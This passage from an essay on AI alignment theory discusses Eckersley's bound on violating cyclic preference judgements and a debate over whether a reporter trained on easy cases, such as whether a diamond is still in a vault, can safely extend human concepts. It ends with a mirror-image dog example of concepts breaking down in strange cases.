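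Sometimes people's judgements form a cycle. Suppose the programmer firmly holds that X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X. Every ranking violates at least one of these judgements. Whatever probabilities the agent gives to the rankings, the chances of violating each judgement therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one judgement has a chance of a third or more of being violated. Eckersley proves the general version, with a bound of 1/n for a cycle of n judgements, and applies it to well-known paradoxes about the value of different populations. Asking the programmer for the same comparisons again would only confirm the cycle. Eckersley recommends that high-stakes systems keep the uncertainty, though he concedes that none of the options for an undecided agent (doing nothing, asking, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better action, or doing research to break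 the tie) is ideal.

### Can an agent extend a person's concepts safely?

If people can answer only some questions, perhaps an agent could learn from those answers and extend them to other questions itself. A debate about *automated ontology identification* was about whether this is possible. It began with a reply to Christiano and colleagues, whose reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

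The reply assumes that we have a procedure for finding such a reporter, given a suitable predictor and human answers to a set of easy cases. The reporter is guaranteed never to answer yes when the truth is no, and to answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set. We can then add the new cases to the training data and run the procedure again. Two reporters that never wrongly answer yes can be combined into one with the same property, so the set of safe answers keeps growing. If a suitable predictor exists at every stage, the process can stop only when the reporter answers every case correctly.

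Proponents of this argument find that conclusion suspicious. In very strange situations, people decide how to extend a concept partly by asking what they need it for. A reporter that got all these cases right would seem to contain a lot of information about human values, even though it was trained only on factual answers to easy questions. The proponents conclude that no procedure can offer both guarantees from a limited set of easy cases, though they acknowledge they have no formal proof.

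One critic replied that the information comes from the assumptions, because anyone who assumes that every case has a correct answer, and that a procedure always finds more of these answers without error, has already assumed most of what the reporter needs to know. Another pointed out that the argument starts with cases that have clear answers and ends with cases where the concept itself is in doubt. The assumption that a suitable predictor always exists is far stronger once the doubtful cases are included, so its surprising consequences are a reason to doubt the assumption rather than the procedure.

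These replies seem right. But as its proponents admit, the argument also doesn't show that successive rounds will eventually cover every case. If the easy set covers 40% of cases and later rounds add 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, every round makes progress but the total never passes 60%.

More practically, the reporter could say when a case is ambiguous, and a planner could look for actions after which the diamond is clearly safe. This again relies on unanimity, and it would be enough for many purposes. But the reporter would have to recognise where its concepts stop applying. Suppose a robot surgeon turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, so the dog seems healthy, but it starves because it can't digest any food on Earth, whose molecules have the opposite handedness. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original, so a reporter that knew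 only the geometry would have no reason to treat the dog differently. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness wouldn't think to ask about it, and might well say yes if the surgeon asked whether a mirror-image dog would do.
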